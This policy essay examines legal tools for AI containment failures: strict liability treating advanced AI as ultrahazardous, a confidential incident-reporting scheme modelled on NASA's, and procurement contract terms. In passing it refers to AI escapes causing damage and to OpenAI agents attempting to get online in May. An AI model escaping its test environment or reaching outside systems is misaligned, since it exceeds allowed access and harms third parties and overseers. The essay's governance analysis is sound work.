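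*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) proposes that liability law treat advanced AI like blasting with dynamite or handling nuclear waste. In most American injury cases, the victim must show negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. For ultrahazardous activities, courts apply strict liability, and the defendant generally pays for the harm however careful it was. Under strict liability, a judge wouldn't have to decide whether OpenAI's network design met the best practice of July 2026.

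Porcaro's version might also make the company that hosts a model and the user who runs it jointly and severally liable, so the victim could recover the whole loss from either. After a mix-up like the one between Anthropic and Irregular, the victim then wouldn't have to show which company had misunderstood the other.

Porcaro acknowledges that the doctrine has limits. Courts have traditionally applied it to activities that threaten physical harm, not data theft or financial loss. State legislatures could extend it, since this area of law belongs mainly to the states. A larger problem is that victims must notice the attack and identify its source. If an escape causes $5 million in damage but only one victim in four recovers its loss, the developer can expect to pay $1.25 million and has a financial reason to spend only that much on prevention. Liability also fails when the damage exceeds everything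 the company owns.

A reporting scheme with legal protection would produce more information. NASA runs a confidential one for US aviation. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, although the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A similar scheme for AI could protect developers from fines for escapes they report promptly but still let victims sue. It should include near misses, such as the attempts by OpenAI's agents to get online in May, because those reports could prevent a later escape.

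The number of reports could be a problem. MacCarthy and Beier cite a September news report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments had gone wrong. Ten analysts who each handled five reports a day would need 200 working days to get through 10,000. The rule would therefore need severity levels, so that companies report contact with an outside system immediately and summarize failed attempts periodically.

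Contract conditions are probably the quickest way to make containment rules binding. A government department could refuse to buy models from a developer that doesn't isolate its hacking tests. This would also give promises like those in the Accord some legal force. In the United States, a contractor that knowingly makes false claims to get paid can owe triple damages under the False Claims Act. Officials would need to inspect test environments as well as read the developer's certificates.

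The contract terms wouldn't apply to a developer that doesn't want the contract. They would cover an outside evaluator such as Irregular only if the contract required the developer to impose the same terms on its evaluators.
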